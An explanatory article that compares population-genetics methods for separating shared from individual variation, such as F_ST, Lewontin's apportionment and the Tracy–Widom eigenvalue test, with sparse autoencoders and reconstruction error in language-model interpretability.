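# Population genetics methods for separating shared signal from individual noise, and their use in interpretability

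## Genotype tables and activation tables

Population genetics studies how the genetic make-up of populations varies and what changes it over generations. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside a neural network, usually by breaking its internal signals into parts a person can understand. Both fields start from a large table of numbers. A geneticist's table has a row for each person and a column for each place in the genome where people differ. An interpretability researcher's table typically has a row for each piece of text a network has processed and a column for each internal quantity. In both cases, the researcher wants to know how much of a row is shared with many other rows because of a common cause, and how much is peculiar to that row.

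According to Coop's *Population and Quantitative Genetics*, R.A. Fisher, Sewall Wright, J.B.S. Haldane and others worked out much of the mathematics of population genetics before the 1940s, without knowing that DNA carried inheritance. Whether these methods would also work on a neural network depends on the similarities and differences between genotype tables and activation tables.

### The genotype table

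A human genome is a sequence of about 3.1 billion chemical letters, and each person carries two copies, one from each parent. Any two copies match at the great majority of positions. Geneticists call a position where people differ by a single letter a single-nucleotide polymorphism, or SNP, and they call the alternative letters alleles. A SNP usually has two alleles, so a researcher can pick one and count whether each person carries 0, 1 or 2 copies of it. Alhusain and Hafez (2018), in *Nonparametric approaches for population structure analysis*, note that this coding has the advantage of turning a pair of letters into an ordinary number. The choice of allele is arbitrary, because counting the other one only swaps the 0s and 2s.

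The allele frequency of a SNP is the share of chromosomes in a population that carry the counted allele. Each person contributes two chromosomes, so the frequency equals the column's mean divided by two. If ten people carry six copies between them, the frequency is 6/20, or 0.3.

If a population mates at random with respect to a SNP, the allele frequency also predicts how many 0s, 1s and 2s the column should contain. Each person's two alleles are then independent draws, so with a frequency of p, a fraction p² of people should have a 2, 2p(1 − p) should have a 1, and (1 − p)² should have a 0. These are the Hardy–Weinberg proportions. At p = 0.3 they are 9%, 42% and 49%. Real populations often fit them remarkably well. As Coop acknowledges, nobody picks a partner at random, but people do pair up at random with respect to most of their SNPs.

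*The average individual genome* (Wright, Beaumont and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly a million whole genomes and found that a typical person differs from the reference genome, the standard sequence against which laboratories compare new ones, at about 4.3 to 5.3 million places. For the median person, 98.4% of those variants are common, meaning they have a frequency above 1%. Most variants in a large catalogue, however, are rare. In a full genotype table, with a row for each person and a column for each variant, most columns are therefore nearly all zeros, even though most of the variants in any one person's row also appear in many other people.

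### Why relatives' genomes are alike

The likeness comes from inheritance. When a parent's body makes an egg or sperm cell, it swaps stretches between its two copies of a chromosome, a process called recombination, and the child receives a mosaic of both. Porubsky, Dashnow and colleagues (2025), in *Human de novo mutation rates from a four-generation pedigree reference*, tracked recombination through a family of 28 people and located 1,503 breakpoints over 22 transmissions from parents to children, or about 68 per transmission. Because there are so few breakpoints among billions of letters of DNA, the stretches are long and neighbouring SNPs tend to be inherited together.

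Mutation adds letters that neither parent had. Porubsky and colleagues counted 74.5 single-letter changes per transmission, and between 98 and 206 new mutations of all kinds. Wright and colleagues, who left out many repetitive regions where mutation is frequent, put the figure near 63. On either count, new mutations make up at most a few in every hundred thousand of a person's variants.

Allele frequencies change at random from one generation to the next, even when no allele confers an advantage, because some people have more children than others and each child inherits only one of a parent's two alleles at each position. Geneticists call this drift. In two groups that seldom intermarry, the frequencies drift independently, and after enough generations an allele can be universal in one group and absent from the other. Such systematic differences between groups are called population structure.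 A common measure of it is F_ST, the share of a SNP's variance that lies between groups. Migration counteracts drift by carrying alleles between groups.

Two alleles are identical by descent when two people inherited them from the same recent ancestor. Parent and child share exactly one such allele at every position. Full siblings share none at a quarter of positions, on average, and third cousins share slightly less than 1% of their genomes by descent. Beyond that, family relationships become hard to distinguish from population history. Ralph and Coop (2013), in *The Geography of Recent Genetic Ancestry across Europe*, searched 2,257 Europeans for long stretches that pairs of people had inherited from a common ancestor, and found an average of 0.74 per pair. Recombination shortens these stretches each generation, so their length indicates roughly when the ancestor lived. The rate of sharing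 fell fairly smoothly with geographic distance, but even people from distant parts of Europe had many common ancestors within the past 1,000 years. National labels were an imperfect guide to sharing, as people in the United Kingdom shared more stretches with people from Ireland (1.26 per pair) than with each other (1.09).

### Activations and features

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer revises a token's list using information from the tokens before it. An activation is the list for one token at one layer. Because the list has a fixed length, it can also be treated as a point, or an arrow, in a space with one dimension per entry. In layers where the network applies an operation to each entry separately, researchers call the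 entries neurons.

Most neurons do not have a single meaning in the way that each SNP has a single position. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore look for features instead, which are properties of the input that the network represents. They usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, which may involve many neurons.

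In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed an explanation for neurons with mixed meanings. They trained tiny networks to represent five made-up features in two dimensions. When all five features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature occurred only rarely, the network stored extra features along overlapping directions. Overlap causes interference, because an active feature also registers weakly as its neighbours, but this does little harm when features are rare and seldom occur together. Storing more features than there are dimensions in this way is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in toy networks and presented it as a hypothesis about large ones.

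### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition holds, the natural columns for an activation table are features, which must first be found. The most popular tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The dictionary's entries are called latents.

An SAE has two halves. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the encoder takes an activation x and gives each latent i a strength:

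fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of weights that scores how well the activation matches latent i's pattern, b is an offset common to all activations, and cᵢ shifts the score up or down. A score below zero becomes zero, which leaves the latent inactive. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the dictionary directions d₁ to dₘ:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Training adjusts all the weights so as to minimise this quantity, averaged over a great many activations:

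‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The left-hand term is the squared length of the reconstruction error x − x̂, the part of the activation that the sum leaves out. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which grows in proportion to the total strength of the latents. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. Each direction has a length of one because training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

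Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents on activations of only 512 neurons. With so many directions in so small a space, countless different sums give the same activation, and only the sparsity penalty narrows them down. The penalty also weakens the latents that should be active. Newer designs avoid this, for example by keeping a fixed number of the strongest latents and setting the others to zero. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, reviews these variants and concludes that reconstruction quality alone cannot rank them.

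### Probes and interventions

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property off the activations, such as whether a sentence is in French. If a probe works, the activations contain that information, but the network doesn't necessarily use it. Lamsiyah and colleagues stress that a good predictor need not correspond to any variable in the model's computation.

To test for use, researchers intervene. They change an activation partway through the network, let the remaining layers run, and see what happens to the output. Ablation sets a latent to zero. Steering pushes the activation along a chosen direction, for instance to make a model answer in another language. To change latent i from fᵢ to a new value fᵢ′ and leave everything else alone, one computes

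x′ = x + (fᵢ′ − fᵢ)dᵢ

This keeps the reconstruction error in place. Replacing the whole activation with an edited x̂ also removes the error, so the measured effect combines the effect of the edit with the effect of removing the error.

An edit can change a model's answer as intended and still mislead researchers about how the model normally works. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case from Makelov and colleagues (2024) in which the edit worked through a pathway that had been dormant until the edit activated it. Ablation can err in the opposite direction, because removing a pathway the network was using will not change its output if a redundant pathway remains.

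### What counts as a row

Neither the geneticists nor the interpretability researchers named above compare their tables with those of the other field. The comparison here is an inference from the common form of the data. It starts with choosing what each row represents, a step that is easy to overlook. What counts as shared or individual depends on that choice.

Take six invented people from two villages, with four SNPs:

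| Row | SNP 1 | SNP 2 | SNP 3 | SNP 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, person 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| North, person 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| North, person 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| South, person 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| South, person 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| South, person 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *North, allele frequency* | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.17 |
| *South, allele frequency* | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 |

With people as rows, the northerners share high counts at SNPs 1 and 2, and the single copy at SNP 4 belongs to person 1. With villages as rows, only the last two lines remain, and the copy at SNP 4 appears only as a frequency of 0.17 for the north. Most early studies of population structure by principal components (the directions along which a table's rows vary most) used populations as rows. Patterson, Price and Reich (2006), in *Population Structure and Eigenanalysis*, preferred individuals because this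 let them examine variation within a population and spot outliers. They were also nervous about using population labels in a first analysis, since such labels may be social constructions. With individuals as rows, they could check the labels against the data afterwards.

An activation table shows the effect more sharply. Here are invented latent strengths for a French sentence and its English translation:

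| Row | "French text" latent | "animal" latent | "sleep" latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| le | 3.1 | 0 | 0 |
| chat | 2.8 | 4.0 | 0 |
| dort | 2.9 | 0 | 1.7 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 0 | 4.2 | 0 |
| sleeps | 0 | 0 | 1.9 |
| *French sentence, mean* | 2.9 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| *English sentence, mean* | 0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

When the rows are the tokens of the French sentence, the "French text" latent is shared across them and the "animal" latent is specific to a single token. If each row is a whole sentence instead, both rows share the animal and the sleeping, and French distinguishes one from the other.

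Researchers build both kinds of table. *Latent Terms* (2026), a study of text-retrieval models, notes in its background section that SAEs for language models normally train on one activation per token. LangSAE, one of the systems in Lamsiyah and colleagues' survey, instead works on embeddings that pool a whole text into one vector. It removes the language component, because someone searching for a passage on a topic may not care which language it is in. A researcher who wants to control the language of a model's answers would treat that same component as signal.

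A row can also be a whole model, in which case rows are related through common training data or a common parent model. The columns must then mean the same thing for every model, such as each model's responses to a fixed set of prompts. SAE latents don't meet this requirement when each model has its own SAE, because latent 4 in one SAE has no particular connection to latent 4 in another, whereas SNP 4 is the same position in everybody.

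### Where the tables differ

SNPs are physical features of DNA that exist before anyone measures them, and a laboratory can measure them again. *Whole-genome sequencing of 490,640 UK Biobank participants* (Carss, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2025) used identical twins as one check on its data, which came from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The twins' genotypes disagreed in 0.036% of cases in regions that are easy to sequence and in 1.65% of cases in difficult regions.

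Latents are estimates, and nobody knows the true features of a real language model to check them against. Even the definition of "feature" is unsettled. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and did not commit to any. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on synthetic data, where the true features are known. The researchers generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, made some far more frequent than others, and built artificial activations from about 20 at a time. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with the correct dictionary size and sparsity. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%. The recovered features were nearly all among the most frequent. A rare feature may therefore never get a latent, whereas a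 rare SNP can be read from the DNA of the person who carries it, even if there is only one carrier.

Those percentages come from synthetic data and don't measure recovery in real models. On real activations, though, Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs whose dictionary directions could barely move from their random starting points scored almost as well as ordinary ones on a standard test of interpretability, 0.87 against 0.90. More encouragingly, Bricken and colleagues found similar features in different models. They took this as a hint that features exist beyond any one network, but remained officially agnostic. Errors in the columns, which geneticists can usually treat as small, may therefore be large when genetic methods are applied to a table of latents.

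The entries also arise differently. A child inherits one of each parent's two alleles by chance, with known odds, so a geneticist can write down the Hardy–Weinberg proportions before seeing any data. A network computes its activations from the input, and the same text gives the same numbers again, apart from rounding. Researchers therefore have no ready-made account of what a column of activations should look like without structure. "Noise" also has a different meaning here, because the reconstruction error is whatever a particular dictionary failed to express, and it may well contain features that thousands of tokens share. Interpretability researchers can overwrite an entry and rerun the network, but geneticists can't do the same experiment on a living person's genome.

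Then there is the shape. UK Biobank has produced two quite different genotype tables from nearly the same people. Sequencing whole genomes gave about 2,100 SNPs per person. An earlier and cheaper method, which tests a preselected set of positions, gave a table that was much closer to square, as *From Normal Variation in Sleep to Clinical Sleep Disorders* reports. Activation tables are lopsided in the other direction:

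| Source | Rows | Columns | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carss and colleagues | 490,640 people | 1.04 billion SNPs | 2,100 columns per row |
| *From Normal Variation in Sleep to Clinical Sleep Disorders* | 489,212 people | 812,428 variants | 1.7 columns per row |
| Bricken and colleagues | 8 billion activations | 512 neurons | 16 million rows per column |
| Bricken and colleagues | 8 billion activations | 131,072 latents | 61,000 rows per column |
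| Korznikov and colleagues | 500 million tokens | 73,728 latents | 6,800 rows per column |

The number of rows and columns overstates how much independent information either kind of table holds. Neighbouring SNPs tend to be inherited together, so a billion columns hold far fewer than a billion independent facts about a person. The tokens in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment came in stretches of up to 512, and tokens from one stretch share most of their context, which leaves roughly a million separate pieces of text. Their 73,728 latents are also all functions of the same 2,304 numbers. The choice of rows affects the table's shape too. A table with a few dozen models as rows and thousands of prompts as columns would have many more columns than rows, as genetic tables usually do.

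## Variation between groups and variation within them

The two invented villages had very different allele frequencies. Real human populations usually differ much less. F_ST measures how much they differ at a SNP as the share of its variance that lies between groups.

### F_ST for one SNP

Take two populations of equal size, A and B, in which an allele has frequencies of 0.3 and 0.7. Draw a chromosome at random from the two populations combined, and write down 1 if it carries the allele and 0 if it doesn't. A variable that equals 1 with probability p, and 0 otherwise, has a variance of p(1 − p). The variance splits as follows:

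- Total: half of all the chromosomes carry the allele, so the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
- Within populations: the variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 in A, and the same in B.
- Between populations: each frequency lies 0.2 from the overall average, so the variance is 0.2² = 0.04.

F_ST is 0.04/0.25, or 0.16, and the other 84% of the variance lies within the populations.

This calculation treats each allele separately. A genotype table instead counts each person's copies as 0, 1 or 2, and people in A average 0.6 copies while people in B average 1.4. If both populations are in Hardy–Weinberg proportions, 28% of the variance in those counts lies between them. This share is higher than the share for single alleles because adding a person's two alleles averages out some of the chance variation.

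Geneticists use more than one definition of F_ST even for single alleles, so a published value is hard to interpret without its formula. *The Difference in the Proportions of Deleterious Variations within and between Populations* describes two common formulas. Nei's gives 0.16 for this example. Hudson's compares pairs of alleles, which differ 58% of the time if they come from different populations and 42% if they come from the same one, and gives (0.58 − 0.42)/0.58, or about 0.28. Weir and Goudet (2026), in *Allelic association analyses*, explain why such definitions disagree. One kind compares pairs from the same population with random pairs from the whole set, and when there are only two populations, half of those random pairs also come from the same population. The discrepancy disappears with many populations.

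### Lewontin's figures and Edwards's reply

The frequencies of 0.3 and 0.7 come from a dispute about human races. In 1972 the geneticist Richard Lewontin collected published data on 17 blood groups and enzymes and sorted the populations into seven groups that roughly followed conventional racial classifications. On average, 85.4% of the diversity lay within single populations, 8.3% between populations of the same race, and 6.3% between races (Novembre 2022, *The background and legacy of Lewontin's apportionment of human genetic diversity*). Lewontin concluded that racial classification had "virtually no genetic or taxonomic significance".

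Lewontin measured diversity by entropy, the average length of the shortest message that would tell someone which allele a chromosome carries. Knowing the person's population would shorten the message by 14.6%, and knowing only their race by 6.3%. Calculations based on variance give nearly the same shares. Later studies mostly put the share within populations at 80–95%, including 89% in one large study of SNPs. The share between races varies more between studies because it depends on how people are assigned to races, and one later study found 12%. Skin colour is an exception, and Novembre notes that one estimate put 91% of its variance between populations.

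Edwards (2003), in *Human genetic diversity*, accepted the figures but rejected the conclusion. A single marker is a poor guide to someone's population, but small differences at many markers add up. In Edwards's example, each person carries one allele per marker. At every marker, one particular allele has a frequency of 0.3 in population A and 0.7 in population B, and the markers are independent of each other within each population. You can guess which population a person comes from by counting the markers where they carry that allele. The guess is A if the count is fewer than half the markers and B if it is more than half, with a coin toss to settle a tie.

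With one marker, this rule is wrong 30% of the time. With ten, someone from A has six or more copies with a probability of 4.7%, and exactly five with a probability of 10.3%. Half of the ties go wrong, so the total error is about 10%. The same calculation gives about 3% for twenty markers:

| Markers | Average count, A and B | Standard deviation within each | Share of the count's variance between A and B | Error |
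|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.46 | 16% | 30% |
| 10 | 3 and 7 | 1.4 | 66% | 10% |
| 20 | 6 and 14 | 2.0 | 79% | 3% |
| 100 | 30 and 70 | 4.6 | 95% | 0.002% |

The gap between the averages grows in proportion to the number of markers, but the standard deviation grows only with its square root. However many markers there are, each still has 84% of its variance within the populations. The information about groups is in the correlations between markers. In the combined population, someone with the allele at one marker probably comes from B, and so is more likely to have it at the next marker too. The correlation between any two markers is only 0.16, but a hundred markers form 4,950 pairs.

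Edwards also showed that the method doesn't need labels. With 100 markers, two people from the same population match at 58 on average, and two people from different populations match at 42. The standard deviation is about 5 in both cases, so the pairs fall into two groups that overlap little, and a researcher can work out who belongs together. (Weaker differences take more people or more markers to detect.)

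Novembre argues that Lewontin and Edwards were both right because they answered different questions. Lewontin asked how much a racial label reveals about a typical allele, while Edwards asked how well the label can be inferred from many alleles together. Novembre cites a study by Witherspoon and colleagues that connects the two questions. With 100 markers, two people from distinct populations were more alike than two people from the same population about 20% of the time, but this never happened with many thousands of markers.

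The same arithmetic applies to any table of data, although none of these geneticists discusses neural networks. The language of a text might explain very little of the variance in any one neuron, yet a probe that reads all the neurons could still identify the language almost perfectly. A researcher who discarded everything that explained little variance could therefore discard something important. However, the numbers in the table depend on the markers being independent within each population. Neurons in the same layer often vary together for reasons other than language, so each additional neuron may add less information than an additional marker does.

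### Three meanings of noise in genetics

The 84% consists of real differences between people's DNA, not noise. However, people often use "noise" for whatever a model of groups doesn't explain, and in genetics the word can refer to at least three things: random sampling, measurement error and individual variation.

Random sampling makes groups look different when they aren't. If a geneticist takes two samples of ten people from a single population in which an allele has a frequency of 0.5, the two sample frequencies will usually differ by chance. Hudson's formula, applied to them directly, gives an F_ST of about 0.05 when the true value is zero. *Estimating FST and kinship for arbitrary population structures* gives a version of the formula that subtracts the expected chance difference. Weir and Goudet distinguish this statistical sampling from evolutionary sampling, in which drift changes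 a population's true frequency. Studying more people reduces the variation from statistical sampling but not the variation from drift, because the population has only one history.

Measurement error occurs when the recorded letter differs from the letter in the DNA. Repeating the measurement reveals such errors, and UK Biobank's comparison of identical twins was informative because it effectively measured the same DNA twice.

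One example of individual variation is a rare variant that only one family carries. It will show up every time a laboratory sequences them, and the parents may pass it on to their children. The variant is noise to someone studying how two populations are related, but it may be what a doctor is looking for.

### What could be noise in a network

Measurements of a network's activations have almost no error, because researchers can read the activations directly and reproduce them. When a chatbot picks its words partly at random, the randomness affects the text, which then determines the activations.

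Sampling has a counterpart in interpretability, because researchers train an SAE on only some texts and from random starting weights, and different texts or weights would give a somewhat different dictionary. Individual variation also has one, because each activation reflects details of its context that few other tokens share.

The reconstruction error can also have sources that don't fit any of the three genetic meanings. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Some latents never activate, and the sparsity penalty weakens others. A dictionary of single directions may need many of them to approximate a feature that traces a curve. The network may also use dense components, which involve many directions at once and so are hard to describe sparsely. Some of these sources are errors by the SAE, and others are real properties of the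 network that the SAE can't express.

### Structure in the reconstruction error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error itself, which they called dark matter. For each experiment, they collected about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear map from the activation x to the error x − x̂ on most of these activations and tested it on the rest. The map accounted for 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, averaged over its coordinates, depending on the SAE. A similar regression accounted for 70–95% of the variance in the error's squared length. Large and small SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens.

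These results are less conclusive than they may seem, because the map predicts the error from the whole activation, which includes the error. If a network added random numbers along ten directions that it used for nothing else, a linear map could recover those numbers perfectly even though they were random. Shi and colleagues similarly caution that the map identifies predictable structure, which needn't consist of interpretable features. Predicting an activation from its surrounding context would be a different test, closer to genetic imputation.

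Engels and colleagues therefore split the error into the part that the map predicted and the part that it didn't, which they called nonlinear, and trained a new SAE on each. The SAE for the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the nonlinear part, and its latents were about five percentage points more interpretable. In the middle layers, with the number of active latents held fixed, the linear part shrank as dictionaries grew but the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant. This suggests that much of the linear part consists of features that a larger dictionary would learn. The nonlinear part is more puzzling. A better way of choosing latents reduced the total error by 3–5% but hardly reduced the nonlinear part.

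The best evidence for real noise comes from experiments with increasingly large dictionaries. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted a curve that levels off with 18.6% of the variance unexplained, although this extrapolates beyond any dictionary they tested. Shi and colleagues describe a related experiment by Gao and colleagues (2024), who trained SAEs on random Gaussian data. Enlarging the dictionary helped far less than it did on activations from GPT-2 small. If activations contain a component like the Gaussian data, no practical dictionary will capture it. Such a component would explain why the curve levels off, but dense or curved features might also explain it.

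Studies from 2025 and 2026 have mostly found more structure. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared general-purpose SAEs with SAEs trained only on clinical text. On clinical text, the specialised SAEs left a smaller error, and a linear map could predict less of that error. Some of what the general-purpose SAEs missed was therefore common to many clinical texts, and an SAE could learn it when it didn't have to cover other kinds of text.

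*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) applied SAEs trained on web text to computer code. The clearest signs of missed structure involved latents that responded to formatting in web text and to whitespace in code. The study also gives a theoretical reason for such omissions. A feature that varies widely while a latent is off can stay in the error even when the dictionary is optimal, and a stronger sparsity penalty lets more structure remain there.

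The size of the error is informative too. According to *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), inputs unlike the training data often have larger errors. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) compared an SAE with Lorsa, a method that decomposes attention (the part of a model that moves information between tokens). The sizes of the two methods' errors were correlated across about 10,000 tokens, so some tokens seem to be hard for both methods to decompose.

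At least one group already extracts features from the reconstruction error. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes an auditing method that reconstructs a model's activations from a shared dictionary, then trains a second SAE on the error.

### What happens when the error is removed

Researchers can test whether the error matters by replacing the activation x with the reconstruction x̂ and measuring how much worse the model gets at predicting the next token, usually as an increase in cross-entropy loss. Engels and colleagues restored either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error. Restoring each part reduced the loss roughly in proportion to that part's size, so leaving out either one made the model's predictions worse.

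In *Shaped SAEs* (2026), ordinary reconstructions recovered 97–99% of the loss, where 100% means the intact model and 0% usually means a model whose activation at that layer has been wiped out. Wiping out a layer can raise the loss so much that even the missing 1–3% may be a large increase. For example, if the loss were 2 for the intact model and 12 with the layer wiped out, recovering 98% would still leave the loss at 2.2, which is 10% too high. The errors also add up across layers. *ReSAE* (2026) replaced four layers of the small model Pythia-1.4B at once, and even the best method raised the loss from 2.260 to 2.398. That method explained less of the variance than standard SAEs did but preserved the model's predictions better.

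This mismatch can be extreme. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs that explained 99.96% of the variance in a layer of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B. A few enormous values put about 99.9% of the layer's variance along a single direction, which the SAEs reconstructed almost perfectly. The SAEs missed 33% of the variance in all the other directions combined. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, the error in the other directions fell by about a third.

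Variance can also exaggerate the importance of what is left out. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) split a model's representations of concepts into two components. One was built from directions that strongly influence the model's output, and held only about 6–7% of the variance. Replacing this component with another concept's put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the other component, which held over 90% of the variance, did so in only 5%. That larger component wasn't an SAE's error, but the experiment shows that a component can hold most of the variance and still have little influence on the output.

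The damage from removing the error may not mean that the error carries information, because a reconstruction may also produce an activation unlike any that the later layers have encountered. According to Engels and colleagues, Gurnee (2024) found that replacing activations with SAE reconstructions did more harm than random changes of the same size, but the excess harm disappeared when follow-up studies compared reconstructions with changes along the difference between two real activations. Reconstruction errors therefore seem to affect the network about as much as ordinary differences between activations do.

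Researchers who trace a model's computations usually keep the error for this reason. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) computes it once on the original input and adds it back as a constant, which preserves the model's output but leaves the error unexplained. Shi and colleagues cite a study of an 18-layer model in which 39% of the influence from input to output, weighted by the strength of each path, went through error terms. That percentage measures influence, so it can't be compared directly with a share of unexplained variance.

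### Whether the error is noise

The network computes the values that make up the reconstruction error, and later layers use them, so the error is not measurement error. Sampling explains at most part of it. Much of the rest resembles what geneticists call individual variation, together with shared structure that a larger or more specialised dictionary would capture. Calling all of this noise would repeat the mistake Edwards attributed to Lewontin, of judging many weak signals one at a time.

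Describing the error as undiscovered features would be just as premature. Nobody has yet established what the nonlinear part is, and some of it may be an artefact of the SAE, so "reconstruction error" is the safer name. A researcher who wants to treat some of it as noise for a particular purpose should first check that removing it leaves the relevant behaviour unchanged.

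## How many components are more than noise

Principal component analysis finds components in any table, even one of random numbers. Each component gives every row a score, and its eigenvalue measures how much of the table's variance those scores capture. In a random table the first component captures more than an average share, because it is defined as the direction in which the rows happen to vary most. Anyone looking for population structure therefore needs to know how large an eigenvalue chance alone would produce. Patterson and colleagues introduced a test for this in population genetics in 2006.

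### The test step by step

The test starts from a table of m people and n SNPs, with fewer people than SNPs.

1. Subtract each SNP's average count from its column, so that every column averages zero.
2. Divide each column by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the SNP's allele frequency. Drift typically moves a frequency by an amount proportional to this quantity in each generation. In Hardy–Weinberg proportions, the division also gives every column the same variance.
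3. For each pair of people, multiply their entries SNP by SNP and add up the products. The total is high if the two people tend to depart from the average in the same direction. These totals form a square matrix with a row and a column for each person.
4. Compute the matrix's eigenvalues. One is always zero, because every column of the table sums to zero. Rescale the other m − 1 so that they average 1.
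5. Estimate the effective number of markers, n′.
6. Convert the largest eigenvalue, λ₁, into a statistic x and compare it with the Tracy–Widom distribution.
7. If x is significant, set λ₁ aside and test the next eigenvalue as though it were the largest in a smaller table. Stop at the first one that isn't significant.

Step 5 allows for neighbouring SNPs that people tend to inherit together. When SNPs are independent and there is no structure, the eigenvalues differ only by chance, and they differ less as the number of SNPs grows. Linked SNPs produce a wider spread, as if the table had fewer columns. The effective number is the number of independent SNPs that would give the observed spread:

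n′ = (m + 1)(Σλ)² / ((m − 1)Σλ² − (Σλ)²)

When the eigenvalues average 1, this reduces to (m + 1)/v, where v is their variance. For 100 people (m = 100), a variance of 0.02 gives about 5,000 effective markers and a variance of 0.1 gives about 1,000, regardless of how many SNPs the laboratory measured.

Geneticists also use simpler versions of the idea. *Genomic prediction using a cost-effective mid-density SNP platform in spring wheat* computes the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², from the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix between markers. If 1,000 SNPs form 100 blocks of ten identical copies, the participation ratio is 100.

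Step 6 uses these formulas:

μ = (√(n′ − 1) + √(m − 1))² / n′

σ = (√(n′ − 1) + √(m − 1)) / n′ × (1/√(n′ − 1) + 1/√(m − 1))^(1/3)

x = (λ₁ − μ) / σ

The largest eigenvalue of a random table usually lies close to μ, which is roughly (1 + √(m/n′))² for a large table, and σ sets the scale of its variation. The Tracy–Widom distribution describes how x varies from one random table to another: x exceeds 0.98 in 5% of tables, 2.02 in 1% and 3.27 in 0.1%. For 100 people and 5,000 independent SNPs, μ is 1.301 and σ is 0.0078. An eigenvalue of 1.3 would be unremarkable, but fewer than one random table in a thousand would have an eigenvalue as large as 1.33.

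Mathematicians first derived this distribution for tables whose entries follow a bell curve, whereas genotypes are 0, 1 or 2. Patterson and colleagues therefore tested it on simulated populations without structure, using 1,000 tables of 100 people and 5,000 unlinked SNPs and another 1,000 of 200 people and 50,000 SNPs. The p-values matched the theory well, and the match was best for small p-values, the range used to judge significance.

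### Why K populations give K − 1 components

Suppose a sample contains two populations, each internally uniform. Everyone in one population gets the same positive score and everyone in the other gets the same negative score, chosen so that the scores sum to zero. People in the same population tend to depart from the overall average at the same SNPs, so these scores capture a lot of variance. With K populations there are K scores to choose, but they must sum to zero across the sample, which leaves K − 1 independent sets of scores. Patterson and colleagues proved that the K − 1 corresponding eigenvalues grow without limit as the sample grows, while the others stay close to 1.

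One of their examples used three African groups: Bantu speakers (grouped with the closely related Yoruba), San and Mandenka. The last column below comes from a separate test of whether the groups' average scores differ. Unlike the Tracy–Widom test, it uses the group labels.

| Component | Eigenvalue | x | p, Tracy–Widom | p, using labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 | 46.2 | below 10⁻¹² | below 10⁻¹² |
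| 2 | 1.40 | 6.7 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | below 10⁻¹² |
| 3 | 1.31 | 0.4 | 0.11 | 0.74 |

The second and third eigenvalues are close enough that someone looking at a plot might have kept both or neither.

Theory predicts K − 1 significant components for K well-separated populations and plenty of data. In a sample from 12 populations, the test found nine, not 11. A population that is a recent mixture of others in the sample doesn't add a component of its own, and very similar populations may need more data to tell apart. The count also depends on the centring in step 1. *Separation of the largest eigenvalues in eigenanalysis of genotype data* (Bryc, Bryc and Silverstein, 2013) skips the centring and proves that K populations then give K large eigenvalues. Its simulation of three populations gave eigenvalues of 48.2, 11.5 and 5.8, followed by 0.27 and 0.26.

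A significant component does not always reflect ancestry. Patterson and colleagues traced one to a few related individuals they should have removed from the sample, and linked another to the plates a laboratory had used to process the DNA.

### The phase change

The theory also predicts how different two populations must be before the test can detect them. Take two populations of equal size. With unlimited SNPs, the leading eigenvalue would be 1 + mF_ST. With only n SNPs, chance variation hides it unless it exceeds 1 + √(m/n). Setting the two expressions equal gives the threshold:

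F_ST = 1/√(mn)

For 1,000 people and 100,000 SNPs, mn is 100 million and its square root is 10,000, so the F_ST threshold is 0.0001. Below it, the largest eigenvalue stays near 1.21, just as it would without any structure. At an F_ST of 0.0002, the theory predicts an eigenvalue of 1.26. Because σ is only 0.0011, this small increase gives an x of about 44, which is overwhelming evidence of structure. Patterson and colleagues call this sudden transition a phase change. They give 0.006 as a typical F_ST between northern and southern Europe, which is 60 times the threshold. They predicted that most large human datasets would show some structure.

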